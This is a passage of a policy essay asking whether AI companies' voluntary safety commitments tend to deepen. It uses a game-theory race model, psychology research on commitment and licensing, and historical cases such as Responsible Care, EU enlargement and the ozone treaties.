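Suppose that Tarn, the invented company from earlier, could gain 100 by dropping a safeguard it has promised. If it drops the safeguard secretly, it has an even chance of getting caught and losing 150, so its expected loss is 75. If it revises its policy openly, it is certain to lose 60 through bad publicity, resignations and lost trust. But if Tarn's rivals also have to keep the safeguard, Tarn loses fewer customers to them by keeping it, and the gain from dropping it falls to 20.

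| Tarn's choice | Expected cost | Net result if rivals are free | Net result if rivals are bound |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the safeguard | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop it secretly | 0.5 × 150 = 75 | 100 − 75 = +25 | 20 − 75 = −55 |
| Revise the policy openly | 60 | 100 − 60 = +40 | 20 − 60 = −40 |

Tarn does best by revising its promise unless its rivals are bound. If they are, it does best by keeping it, even though its managers are no more virtuous than before.

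While rivals are free, a heavier penalty for breach would not be enough to make Tarn keep its promise. If Tarn lost 300 when caught, secretly dropping the safeguard would leave it 50 worse off on average, but it could still revise the policy and come out 40 ahead. American consumer law may put companies in roughly this position, because it punishes misleading statements more readily than openly announced changes. Making revision more costly would not be enough either. If revising cost 110 and the penalty for breach stayed at its original level, Tarn would drop the safeguard secretly for an expected gain of 25. Tarn keeps its promise only if the gain from dropping the safeguard is smaller than both the expected penalty for breach and the cost of revision.

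The chance of getting caught also affects what outsiders can observe. If it were below 40 per cent, the expected penalty for a secret breach would be below 60, and Tarn would rather breach secretly than revise. Poor monitoring could thus lead to few revisions and no known breaches, which would look like good compliance.

### A model of the race

The example assumes the gain from dropping a safeguard. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) derives it from a mathematical model of two companies racing to build a powerful AI system. The model uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing well, and the researcher works out which strategies become common.

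In each round of development, a company can act safely, which costs 1 and proceeds at speed 1, or unsafely, which costs nothing and proceeds at a higher speed, *s*. The companies share a small market income each round in proportion to their speed. The first to finish, which takes about 100 rounds at speed 1, receives a prize of 10,000, and companies that finish together split it. But a company that has always acted unsafely has a probability *r* of suffering a disaster and losing everything it has gained.

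With *s* at 1.5 and a market income of 4 per round, as in the paper's main examples, the formulas give each company roughly these average payoffs per round:

| Risk of disaster, *r* | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 51 | 69 | 137 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 51 | 31 | 61 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 51 | 19 | 38 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 51 | 8 | 15 | 1 |

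The row for a risk of 0.6 illustrates the sceptics' argument. Each company would get 51 if both were careful and only 31 if neither was. But a company can get 61 by taking risks against a careful rival, which leaves the rival with almost nothing. Unsafe development therefore spreads even though both companies would prefer that neither did it.

The paper divides the possible races into three zones. If we ignore the small sums, the zone depends on *s* × (1 − *r*), the speed of unsafe development multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. When this product is below one third, safe development spreads without any help. Between one third and 1, unsafe development spreads, although the companies would do better if both were safe. Above 1, the companies do better if both take risks. For example, when the risk of disaster is 0.1, each gets 69 instead of 51.

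In the low-risk zone, punishing all risk-taking causes what Han and colleagues call over-regulation. In their model, a company can punish an unsafe rival by slowing it down, but this also slows the company itself. When punishment slowed the rival a lot and the punisher only a little, safe development became common in much of the low-risk zone, so companies gave up gains they could have had with little danger. A regulator could avoid this by punishing risk-taking only in the middle zone, but it would need to know the speed and the risk beforehand. With a new technology, people may not know these until it is widely used, when changes are much harder to make.

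Han and colleagues then let the companies make an agreement before the race. Each could promise to act safely, and the agreement took effect only if both signed. A company that refused could take risks without penalty. A company that signed and then acted unsafely could be slowed down by its rival or by an outside institution.

Companies could now openly refuse to sign, sign and cheat, sign and behave, stay safe without signing, or sign, behave and punish cheats. At low risk, those that refused and took risks became the most common, so the agreement did not suppress useful risk-taking. In the lower part of the middle zone, the punishers took over. They caught cheats, and they acted unsafely when a rival refused to sign, so refusing gave the rival no advantage over them. At higher risk, companies that stayed safe without signing became the most common. When punishing slowed the punisher as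 much as the cheat, some cheats survived. Results were similar when an institution did the punishing, though halving its penalty weakened them in the middle zone.

The result is less favourable to present-day safety frameworks than the paper's title might suggest. Companies in the model can decline to sign, but they can't rewrite the agreement once they have signed. The model therefore leaves out open revision, the most profitable of Tarn's choices. The companies can also see a breach and respond to it during the race. Han and colleagues themselves say that such commitments are closer to enforced law than to ordinary soft law like codes of conduct and professional guidelines.

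The model's treatment of disasters matters even more for AI. In the model, a disaster wipes out the gains of the company that took the risk, but its careful rival loses nothing, and the payoffs leave out the public. If a disaster could kill bystanders, some of the risk-taking that the model counts as beneficial would not be, and punishing it would not be over-regulation.

The version with agreements has only two companies, each of which is consistently safe or unsafe when it has no agreement. In an earlier version without agreements, the zone in which safety spreads by itself disappeared as more companies joined the race. The results are calculated rather than observed in AI companies. They also concern one fixed standard of safety, so at most they explain how a promise might last. For a commitment to deepen, the companies would have to agree on a stricter standard later, and the model includes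 no reason for them to do so.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Han and colleagues' results suggest that commitments last or grow only when rivals match them or someone can punish a breach. How much punishment is needed depends on the danger. In the table, at a risk of 0.75, a company gets 51 by staying safe alongside a safe rival and 38 by taking risks, so matching is enough once each company trusts the other. At a risk of 0.6, a company would gain 10 by cheating, so a penalty is needed as well.

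A company can respond to competitive pressure by making its promise conditional on what its rivals do. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks what AI companies do about safety, recommends this for measures that would help if every frontier lab took them but would be costly and ineffective for one lab alone. The lab commits to the measure if it gets assurance that all the others will take it too, and explains what would count as assurance. Campos suggested similar wording in 2023. A company would promise to follow a sufficient set of safety measures if every other lab above a certain size did so, under a reliable enforcement mechanism and with government approval to cooperate.

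Such a promise lets a company say what it would accept without agreeing to fall behind. It could also test the common excuse that a company would be more careful if its rivals let it. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to answer a similar question about whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included all relevant parties. Amodei has said that a pause is both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His answer would show whether he would still object if those states paused too.

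When a pledge applies only if every rival does the same, one uncooperative rival can excuse everyone else. In June 2026, Anthropic pledged to slow down if every rival did too, and Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept". A company could make a generous-sounding promise because it expects never to have to keep it.

However, a promise need not depend on every rival agreeing. Suppose Tarn has four equally important rivals, and each one that adopts the safeguard reduces Tarn's gain from dropping it by 20. With all four bound, the gain is 20, as before. With three bound, it is 40, still less than the 60 Tarn would lose by openly revising its promise. Tarn could therefore promise to act once three rivals had agreed, and keep its word even if the fourth never agreed. The fourth would have an advantage, and the arrangement would fail if that rival were large enough to take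 most of the market.

Companies also need a way to know whether the condition has been met. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed capability thresholds that all labs would share, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It published its own perplexity figures as a first step. But according to UA.News, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that labs calculate perplexity differently, which makes their results hard to compare. OpenAI also said that every frontier lab should be willing to promise not to build superintelligence if doing so would mean giving up human control. It did not make its own promise conditional on whether other labs agreed, and it did not name a body to check that labs kept the promise.

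Competition law may also get in the way, because an agreement between rivals to slow down could count as collusion. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Campos included government approval in his wording because of this legal risk. Altman argued in September that companies need not wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to start reassuring the public, for instance through independent auditors. That seems right for measures each company can adopt separately, but it helps less with an agreed limit on how fast they all go.

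Companies sometimes match each other without any formal condition, as OpenAI did over embedded evaluators, so matching doesn't always have to be arranged beforehand. But admitting evaluators is probably a much smaller sacrifice than pausing a training run.

### Penalties without a regulator

A reader who had worked on voluntary commitments in other industries objected to the Center for AI Safety's claim that companies could break their AI safety commitments without serious consequences. A company that abandons a promise looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own staff. If it used the promise to sell a product, it may face a claim for deceptive advertising, and if it is publicly traded, shareholders may sue over misleading statements. Large organisations also find it easier to create teams and procedures than to get rid of them. If this objection is right, Tarn's figure of 60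 is too low.

Repeated dealings could considerably increase the penalty for breaking a commitment. A company has to recruit every year, renew contracts with customers and ask governments for their trust, and recruits, customers and governments can all remember its last broken promise. If Tarn loses 60 at once by revising the policy and another 10 in each of the next five years, it loses 110 in total, more than the 100 it would gain. If the Race to the Top works as Amodei describes, recruits and customers can supply part of the penalty that Han and colleagues have a rival or an institution impose.

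But recruits and customers can punish only what they learn about. With revision at 110, Tarn would still gain 25 on average by secretly dropping the safeguard. If embedded evaluators raised the chance of catching this from 50 to 80 per cent, the expected penalty would be 120, and Tarn would do best to keep its promise. Market pressure and outside checking may therefore work better together than either does alone.

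Employees and customers also need a better company to move to. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both companies of rushing towards self-improving superintelligence, according to UA.News. The employer loses a researcher and some reputation when someone resigns like this, but the resignation does less to reward a more careful competitor if the person leaving doesn't think there is one. Customers face a similar problem when the most capable product comes from a company they trust less.

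Finally, repeated dealings matter only to a company that expects them to continue. In Han and colleagues' race, the final prize is far larger than everything the companies earn along the way, so a company has little reason to protect its income from later rounds. OpenAI says it wants a competitive market in which many companies can succeed, not a race with a single winner. A company that expects such a market has good reason to protect its reputation, but one that expects the next model to settle the contest may decide that losing some trust is acceptable.

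## Whether small obligations lead people and organisations to larger ones

A table of gains and losses may leave out some of a company's reasons for keeping a promise. Making the promise might change how the company's managers see themselves, or who works there and what they work on. Psychologists have studied the first possibility since the 1960s by making a small request of a randomly chosen group and then a large request of everyone. The people who never received the small request show how many would have agreed to the large one anyway, a comparison that Tarn's list of dates could not provide.

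### The foot in the door

*Compliance Without Pressure* (Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, 1966) reports two experiments in Palo Alto, California. In the first, a caller claiming to be from an invented consumers' group telephoned housewives and asked some of them eight questions about the soaps they used. Three days later he called back and asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house, going through the cupboards and listing every household product. In the second experiment, someone went door to door asking people to sign a petition or display a small sign. Two weeks later a different person from a different organisation asked to put a large, badly lettered "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn.

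| First contact | Agreed to the large request |
|---|---:|
| **Experiment 1: home visit** | |
| Answered the questions about soap | 52.8% |
| Agreed to answer, but the caller never asked the questions | 33.3% |
| Heard about the survey, but received no request | 27.8% |
| None | 22.2% |
| **Experiment 2: lawn sign** | |
| Small sign about safe driving | 76.0% |
| Petition about safe driving | 47.8% |
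| Small sign about keeping California beautiful | 47.6% |
| Petition about keeping California beautiful | 47.4% |
| None | 16.7% |

Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who grant a small request start to see themselves as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". This became known as the self-perception explanation, which holds that people work out what they are like partly from what they do. Another explanation is that people want to be consistent, or at least to appear so. Among those who had first signed a petition about something else, 47.4 per cent accepted the lawn sign. This suggests that the first request made people more cooperative in general, and did not only strengthen their views on driving.

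The second row of the table may matter most for AI companies. A company that signs an if-then commitment may not have to do anything expensive for years, which puts it in much the same position as the women who agreed to answer questions but never had to. Those women were not reliably more willing to accept the visit than women who had received no earlier call. With 36 women in each group, however, the difference between the women who answered and those who only agreed could be chance.

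The self-perception explanation also has a weakness (Dolinski, 2009). People receive several other requests every day. In the two weeks between visits, a householder in Palo Alto would have granted some requests and refused others, and each answer should have affected their view of themselves. It is hard to see why agreeing to display one small sign would outweigh all those other answers.

Later researchers mostly found much smaller effects. In *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983), Arthur Beaman and colleagues reported that nearly half of the experiments they reviewed had found no effect or an effect in the wrong direction. In *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon estimated that the correlation between receiving the small request and granting the large one was .17 even under the best conditions. That is roughly equivalent to 58.5 per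 cent of people agreeing after the small request and 41.5 per cent agreeing without it. The equivalent correlations are about .32 for Freedman and Fraser's first experiment and about .59 for the most successful condition of their second.

Dillard and colleagues also found that the request had to serve a good cause, and that the result depended on whether the first request came with an incentive. Self-perception would explain the second finding, because people who are rewarded for helping can attribute their help to the reward. An executive who signs a safety pledge at the White House is also rewarded, and may conclude that he signed for the publicity or to please the president.

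In *The Foot-in-the-Door Compliance Procedure*, Jerry Burger (1999) tried to explain the uneven results. He concluded from several meta-analyses that a first request sets off multiple processes at once, some of which make people less willing to grant the second. The effect was stronger when people had actually carried out the first request, when it took some effort, when someone had called them helpful, and when the second request continued the first. It was weaker when people learned that few others had agreed. A company that keeps a safety promise and sees its rivals ignore theirs would be in that last situation.

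Even Freedman and Fraser's original procedure no longer works reliably. Gamian-Wilk and Dolinski repeated it in Poland and Ukraine in 2003 and again in 2013 (*The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later*, 2020). In 2003 it worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and in 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. They note that nobody has matched the size of the effect Freedman and Fraser found.

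### When a good act excuses a bad one

A small good deed can also make people behave worse afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. In a 2001 experiment, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller gave some students the chance to reject blatantly sexist statements. Those students were then more willing than others to say that a stereotypically male job would suit a man better. Having shown that they were not sexist, they apparently felt freer to say something that might sound sexist.

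By 2015, Irene Blanken and two colleagues had combined 91 of these experiments. *Moral Licensing* (Donnelly, 2024), a set of slides on replicating this research, reports that they found an average effect of 0.31, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.31 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had done the good deed would behave worse than a randomly chosen person who had not about 59 per cent of the time. The foot-in-the-door correlation of .17 converts to about 0.35 on the same scale, so on these estimates the two opposite effects are almost equally large.

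Publication bias may have exaggerated the licensing figure, since journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Kuper and Bott, in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (2019), tried two corrections for this. One left an effect of 0.18 and the other left none (−0.05), and they thought the true figure could lie in between. Blanken herself had already failed to find the effect in three experiments with 105, 150 and 940 participants (Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues, *Three attempts to replicate the moral licensing effect*, 2014). But those experiments all tried to make people feel virtuous in the same way, and the researchers concluded that this method probably didn't work. Donnelly notes that a large replication project did reproduce Monin and Miller's result, though with a smaller effect.

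Whether participants were observed may explain part of the disagreement. Rotella, Jung and colleagues, in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correction for publication bias, the licensing effect was 0.51 where other people could see what participants did and practically zero where nobody could. The researchers suggest that people earn a good reputation through a good deed, which then lets them behave slightly worse without looking bad. Many recent experiments have taken place online, where nobody is watching, which could be why so many found no effect. However, the analysis compares different experiments, and those with observers may have differed in other ways.

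If moral licensing works through reputation, public safety commitments are likely to produce it, because companies make them for others to see. A company known for caution could launch a risky model and attract less suspicion than a company with a worse reputation. Those who are supposed to punish a broken commitment might then be slower to notice it.

The effect of a good first act also seems to depend on the kind of decision that follows. Ferguson and colleagues (2024) combined 217 effects from 31,242 participants and found that a good first act reliably led to licensing only in experiments that measured bad behaviour afterwards, such as cheating. Foot-in-the-door experiments instead ask people for another favour. A company that has published a safety framework might therefore agree more readily to let in an auditor and also be more willing to launch a model of doubtful safety. Counting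 its written commitments would capture only the first of these effects.

Which effect occurs may depend on how much a good act demands. One suggestion Donnelly lists is that acts requiring no sacrifice lead to licensing, while those that require some lead to consistency. This would make sense if people learn little about themselves from an act that took no effort. It would also be a reason to doubt that easy early pledges lead to larger ones. But Donnelly describes the question of when each effect occurs as "not well-understood", and the effects are too small to predict what a particular company will do.

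### Putting more into a failing choice

People can also become attached to a decision after it has gone wrong, a pattern that management researchers call escalation of commitment. Barry Staw (1976) tested it in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, with 240 business students playing a company's financial officer. Half chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research and development, and the rest learned that a previous officer had chosen. All the students then saw figures showing that the chosen division had done well or badly over the next five years, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. On average, the originally chosen division received the following amounts.

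| Who made the first choice | Division then did badly | Division then did well |
|---|---:|---:|
| The student | $13.07 million | $9.18 million |
| Someone else | $9.43 million | $8.35 million |

In Staw's experiment, students who had chosen a division themselves gave it $3.64 million more than students who had inherited the choice. Both groups saw the same bad figures, so the division's need for money doesn't explain the difference. Staw attributed it to self-justification, because the students who had chosen the division wanted their choice to turn out right. The students were spending imaginary money in a single session and didn't have to answer to a boss or shareholders, so the size of the effect in a real company could be quite different.

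Escalation makes people defend what they have already chosen, which at a frontier AI company is usually a larger model. Optimists hope that an executive who has publicly backed a safeguard will keep paying for it when it proves expensive, and this may happen, but the same executive has probably put much more money and reputation into data centres and training runs. If a new model behaves dangerously in testing, the person who championed it has a personal reason to pay for another round of training in the hope of fixing it, while a newcomer might be readier to shelve it.

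An early commitment can also entrench a poor safeguard. A company that has spent three years on a test it invented may keep refining that test after better ones become available. Its commitment would appear to deepen as it became more specific and expensive each year, without making anyone safer.

### Policy on paper and what people do

A company can also make a promise without changing its behaviour. John Meyer and Brian Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect a respectable organisation to have them. Because these policies may get in the way of daily work, managers keep them separate from it, so the organisation can show the policies to visitors while its staff work as before. Sociologists call this decoupling. It can happen without any plan to deceive, because everybody can assume in good faith that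 somebody else is following the policy.

Meyer and Rowan expected such organisations to avoid close inspection because an inspector would find the gap. This might help explain why none of the twelve safety frameworks promised outside evaluators the freedom to publish, though companies also have commercial secrets to protect.

Share buybacks provide some of the clearest evidence of decoupling. Investors usually welcome the news that a company will buy back its own shares, and James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001) found in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* that many American companies announced buybacks they did not carry out. This was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board and where the company had ties to others that had already done it. The second finding suggests that companies can learn from one another how to make a promise without keeping it.

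In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen (2013) defended the gap between what companies say about corporate social responsibility (CSR) and what they do. They argued that talking about ideals it has not reached may move a company towards them. Employees may ask why the company isn't what it claims to be, and critics and customers can quote its words back at it. If critics attack every company whose practice falls short of its statements, companies will learn to promise only what they already do, and their promises will no longer lead them to improve.

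Their paper is a theoretical argument and doesn't measure how often this happens. Testing it is difficult because a company that has done nothing can always say that it is still on its way. But the two accounts predict different things over time. If talk is changing practice, the gap between them should narrow, and people inside the company should be gaining money or authority to narrow it. If the company has decoupled talk from practice, its documents may improve for years while the staff assigned to carry them out stay few and powerless.

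Decoupling can also undermine itself. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), András Tilcsik described a government agency in a post-communist country that had adopted a formal budgeting procedure for show. To make this convincing, its managers recruited people who knew the procedure, many of whom believed in it. As their numbers grew and they rose through the agency, the recruits began to use the procedure to make actual decisions. The managers' insincere commitment had led to a deeper one they had not wanted, which is about as close to a ratchet as this research comes. Something similar could happen in an AI company that hires a safety team for appearances, provided that the team stays and can influence decisions. But Tilcsik's case was a single agency, and it had no competitor that was saving money by not following the procedure in practice.

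### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry moved from general principles to compulsory outside checks, roughly the full sequence that optimists predict for AI. In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, majority-owned by the American company Union Carbide, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical producers had already drafted a statement of safety principles, and after the disaster their association made signing it a condition of membership. The programme became known as Responsible Care, and the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988.

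American members had to accept a set of principles and work towards six codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency response. At first they assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. The association had not publicly expelled any company for ignoring the codes when Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

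Since 1987, US law had required plants above a certain size to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to the government. King and Lenox used the reports up to 1996 to compare companies that joined Responsible Care with companies that stayed out. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the amount expected for its size and industry. Companies that joined were dirtier to begin with than comparable companies that did not. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

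This doesn't prove that the programme had no effect. If non-members copied the codes, both groups would have become cleaner and the comparison would have missed the improvement. Members were also larger and better known, and may have joined because they expected trouble over their emissions. To address this second problem, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members from 1988 to 2001. It estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to the comparison plants.

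Yet a companion paper by the same two researchers, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69 per cent. Because the same people produced both results, it is hard to accept one and dismiss the other. A plausible explanation for the difference is that an accident destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and gets into the news, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine pollution. If so, AI companies may take voluntary promises to protect their model weights more seriously than promises about harms to strangers, because a company whose weights are stolen loses its most valuable property.

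Members also gained from the programme whether or not they polluted less. An accident at one chemical company used to hurt the share prices of the others, and Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that this happened less after Responsible Care began. Investors had apparently started to treat the members as safer. That would reward a company for joining but give it little reason to follow the codes afterwards.

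In 2002 the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, decided to make certification by outside auditors compulsory for its members. This was a deeper obligation than self-assessment. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's pollution data stop in 2001, so their results cover the programme only before this change. Evidence from a similar scheme suggests that certification could have helped. ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, already required outside audits, and Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash (2005) found in *Covenants with Weak Swords* that certified American plants reduced their emissions more than comparable uncertified plants. But companies choose whether to seek an ISO certificate, and careful companies may be the ones that do. Such auditors also check whether a company has a working system for managing its emissions, but do not set a limit on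 them.

### What made Responsible Care stricter

The earlier programme could have led to certification in several ways. Auditors could check members against its codes, and the association had begun to offer optional outside verification in the 1990s, so some members knew what it involved. By claiming to be responsible, the industry also gave critics a standard to hold it to. When researchers used government data to show that members were no cleaner than non-members, the association needed to repair a reputation it would not have had without the programme.

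But the decision came soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when politicians feared terrorists might target chemical plants. In 2002 the association also added a code on security. Members had good reason to want a credible programme before Congress wrote its own rules, and they might have wanted one regardless of what they had promised in 1988.

Canada helps a little in separating these causes. Its association had introduced outside verification by the mid-1990s, with members of the public on the teams, so the programme could become stricter without the fear of terrorism. The American members had this working example for years but didn't make outside verification compulsory. This suggests that codes and a tested procedure were not enough for them, and that the pressure of 2001 and 2002 probably mattered. The earlier programme probably determined the form of the response. Chemical companies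 outside the association faced the same attacks and the same Congress, but had no trade association programme that required certification.

The American case is at least partly a ratchet by the refusal test, because companies that accepted self-assessment in 1988 would probably have rejected compulsory audits, given how long they kept audits optional. Membership also made it harder to go back, since a company that didn't want the auditors had to leave the association and explain why. By contrast, an AI company that publishes its own safety framework can rewrite it without leaving an association.

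### From a person to a company

A company has no self-image to protect, so this psychology affects it only through its managers, who eventually leave. In Staw's experiment, students who inherited someone else's choice were much less attached to it, and the same seems to be true of real executives. Staw, Sigal Barsade and Kenneth Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the Credit Window*, followed 132 California banks and found that they recognised and wrote off bad loans more readily after their senior managers changed. The new managers hadn't made the loans, so they had less to lose by admitting that the money was gone.

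A change of leadership weakens a company's attachment to both its safety commitments and its projects, which could help or harm safety. The executive who announced a commitment may feel bound by it or fear looking like a hypocrite, but a successor or new directors can present a retreat as correcting someone else's mistake. A successor who feels no attachment to the company's largest training project may also be more willing to stop it.

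The commitments that survive a change of staff are mostly those that other people have come to depend on. If a commitment has created a department, its employees have jobs and professional standards to defend, as Tilcsik's budget specialists did. A contract with an outside auditor or a condition of membership binds the next chief executive as much as the last one. To judge how firmly a company is committed, an outsider should therefore ask who would object if the commitment were dropped and whether they could do anything about it, rather than rely on how sincere the founders sound.

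The size of the requests also limits how far the experiments apply. Freedman and Fraser asked people for two hours in their kitchen or space on their lawn. Agreeing was a minor inconvenience and gave no neighbour an advantage. An AI company that agrees to a long pause may lose customers to its rivals, and its lawyers and finance staff can estimate that loss before it decides. An executive's wish to be consistent could tip a close decision, such as whether to give an auditor a little more access, but it is unlikely to outweigh a large loss of customers.

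## Whether states deepen their limited pledges

States have been making limited promises for much longer than AI companies have, and a few of those promises have led to much stronger ones. In 1985 a group of governments agreed to do little about damage to the ozone layer beyond studying it. By 1996 the industrialised countries had almost stopped making the chemicals mainly responsible. Other promises are still about as weak as when governments made them. The comparison with companies is loose, because a treaty legally binds any state that ratifies it. But no higher authority can make a state join, and few treaties carry much penalty for states that ignore them.

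### The price of an empty threat

The theory of audience costs comes from research on military crises. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis in which two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down loses support, and loses more the longer the public confrontation has lasted. Eventually one leader may prefer war to backing down, even if the original dispute was not worth fighting over. The other leader then has good reason to give way. Fearon expected democracies to benefit most, because their leaders answer to voters.

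If this is right, every public step makes going back harder, as a ratchet requires. But this effect is difficult to observe, because leaders who expect an empty threat to hurt them badly won't make one. The threats that leaders abandon may therefore be mostly those that do them little harm.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by using survey experiments. He asked Americans to imagine that one country had invaded another. In one version, the US president said he would stay out, and did. In another, he threatened to drive the invaders back but did nothing. The invaders won in both versions, but 49 per cent of people disapproved of the president who had made the threat, against 33 per cent for the one who had not. This 16-point difference is the audience cost, and it seemed to come from concern about the reputation of the country or its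 leader.

Tomz also found that the penalty for backing down rose with the level of escalation. Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck (2011) point out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that this held only for presidents who backed down once fighting had begun. A show of force beforehand made no clear difference, so leaders may not be able to raise the penalty step by step, as they can in Fearon's model.

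Real presidents can also muddy the story. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders nearly always left themselves room. They warned of unspecified consequences at an unspecified time, and if they later retreated they could say that the opponent hadn't done quite what they had warned against, or that some cheap measure, such as boycotting the Olympics, had carried out the threat. (The phrase "as appropriate", which Stelling and colleagues found in many safety frameworks, gives a company the same kind of room.)

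Snyder and Borghard also think that people care more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what he said. They found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) tested this with a survey experiment on trade. People who already had a firm view on trade policy reacted only mildly to news that the government had broken an agreement, while people without one reacted more strongly. Bearce and Cook (2015) write that other tests of audience costs have had "somewhat mixed results".

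On this evidence, breaking a clear public promise probably hurts a leader somewhat. Breaking a promise hurts least when it was vague or when the leader's supporters never wanted it kept, and leaders have some control over both.

### Europe's promise to the east

A government may also find it hard to refuse a request because it has for years professed the principle behind that request. In *The Community Trap*, Frank Schimmelfennig (2001) used this idea, called rhetorical entrapment, to explain why the European Union admitted former communist countries.

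Since the 1950s the European Community had presented itself as open to Europe's democracies. This position required little of it while Soviet power kept half the continent out. After 1989 Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia wanted to join. Germany and Britain were sympathetic, but France, Spain and several others expected the newcomers to compete with them for farm and regional subsidies and reduce their influence. In 1991 the Community offered agreements on trade and cooperation with no promise of membership, and President Mitterrand of France said membership might take decades. Schimmelfennig thought self-interest and bargaining power explained this first result well.

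Former communist countries that wanted to join the European Community, and their allies, accused the Community of betraying its own principles, which they quoted. Governments that opposed enlargement could hardly reply that subsidies mattered more than democracy, so they raised technical difficulties or kept quiet. At Copenhagen in June 1993, the member governments agreed that the associated countries could join once they met political and economic conditions. Eight former communist countries became members in 2004.

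This passes the refusal test, since several governments had resisted in 1991 what they accepted two years later. Why they accepted it is less certain. Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova (2003) argued in *National Interests, State Power, and EU Enlargement* that enlargement would put little burden on the existing members and benefit them in the long term, so they might have agreed even without the risk of embarrassment. The existing members also secured terms that favored them. They could restrict the entry of workers from the new countries for up to seven years, and they initially gave the new countries' farmers a quarter of the direct payments that their own received. Perhaps they admitted the applicants because of the principles they professed but set the terms according to their interests.

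Turkey has benefited less from the European Union's professed principles than Poland and Hungary did. It signed an association agreement in 1963 that mentioned eventual membership and began accession talks in 2005, but the talks have long been stalled. Opponents of Turkish membership could cite the Union's own conditions on democracy and the rule of law, so they could refuse without contradicting themselves. Poland and Hungary also had powerful supporters among the member states, in a forum where reluctant governments had to give an answer.

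### How the ozone agreements tightened

By the early 1980s many scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted to ban most CFC sprays. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its manufacturers little at first. Neither side gave way, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs. It committed governments to do research and share information, and provided for later protocols that could go further.

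| Year | Agreement | Main obligation on industrialised countries |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Cooperate on research, with no limits on CFCs |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Halve CFC use by 1999 |
| 1990 | London changes | End CFC use by 2000 and help to pay for developing countries' transition |
| 1992 | Copenhagen changes | End CFC use by 1996 |
| 2016 | Kigali Amendment | Cut hydrofluorocarbons, a CFC substitute that warms the climate, by 85 per cent by 2036 (most countries) |

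The negotiators at Montreal included a procedure for tightening the limits in the agreement. Experts had to review the science and the available technology at least every four years. The members could then speed up the cuts for any chemical already on the list. If they could not all agree, a two-thirds vote was enough, and the decision bound even those who had voted against it. Each state had to ratify an amendment only when new chemicals were added. The members have made these decisions by consensus, but a government that wanted to hold out knew that the others could outvote it.

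Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the agreement, and later to stop exporting CFCs to them. As more countries joined, a country that stayed out had fewer places to buy or sell them. China and India joined in the early 1990s, after the London meeting had set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change.

But other things changed besides the agreement. Two months after the Vienna meeting, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. In March 1988 a panel organised by NASA concluded that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere, and within weeks DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. DuPont had already come to support international limits in 1986, partly because it expected to sell substitutes if regulation created a market for them.

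Governments might have got rid of CFCs without the treaties. In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good*, James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) noted that many countries cut their CFC emissions in the late 1980s before the protocol required them to, and argued that this fitted ordinary self-interest. That is a good reason not to credit the protocol with the first cuts. Their argument explains less about the countries that joined later, which had less to gain from protecting the ozone layer at their own expense and responded to the trade rules and funding. Scientific evidence probably did the most to push governments to act, and the treaty turned that pressure into obligations with deadlines much faster than a new negotiation would have.

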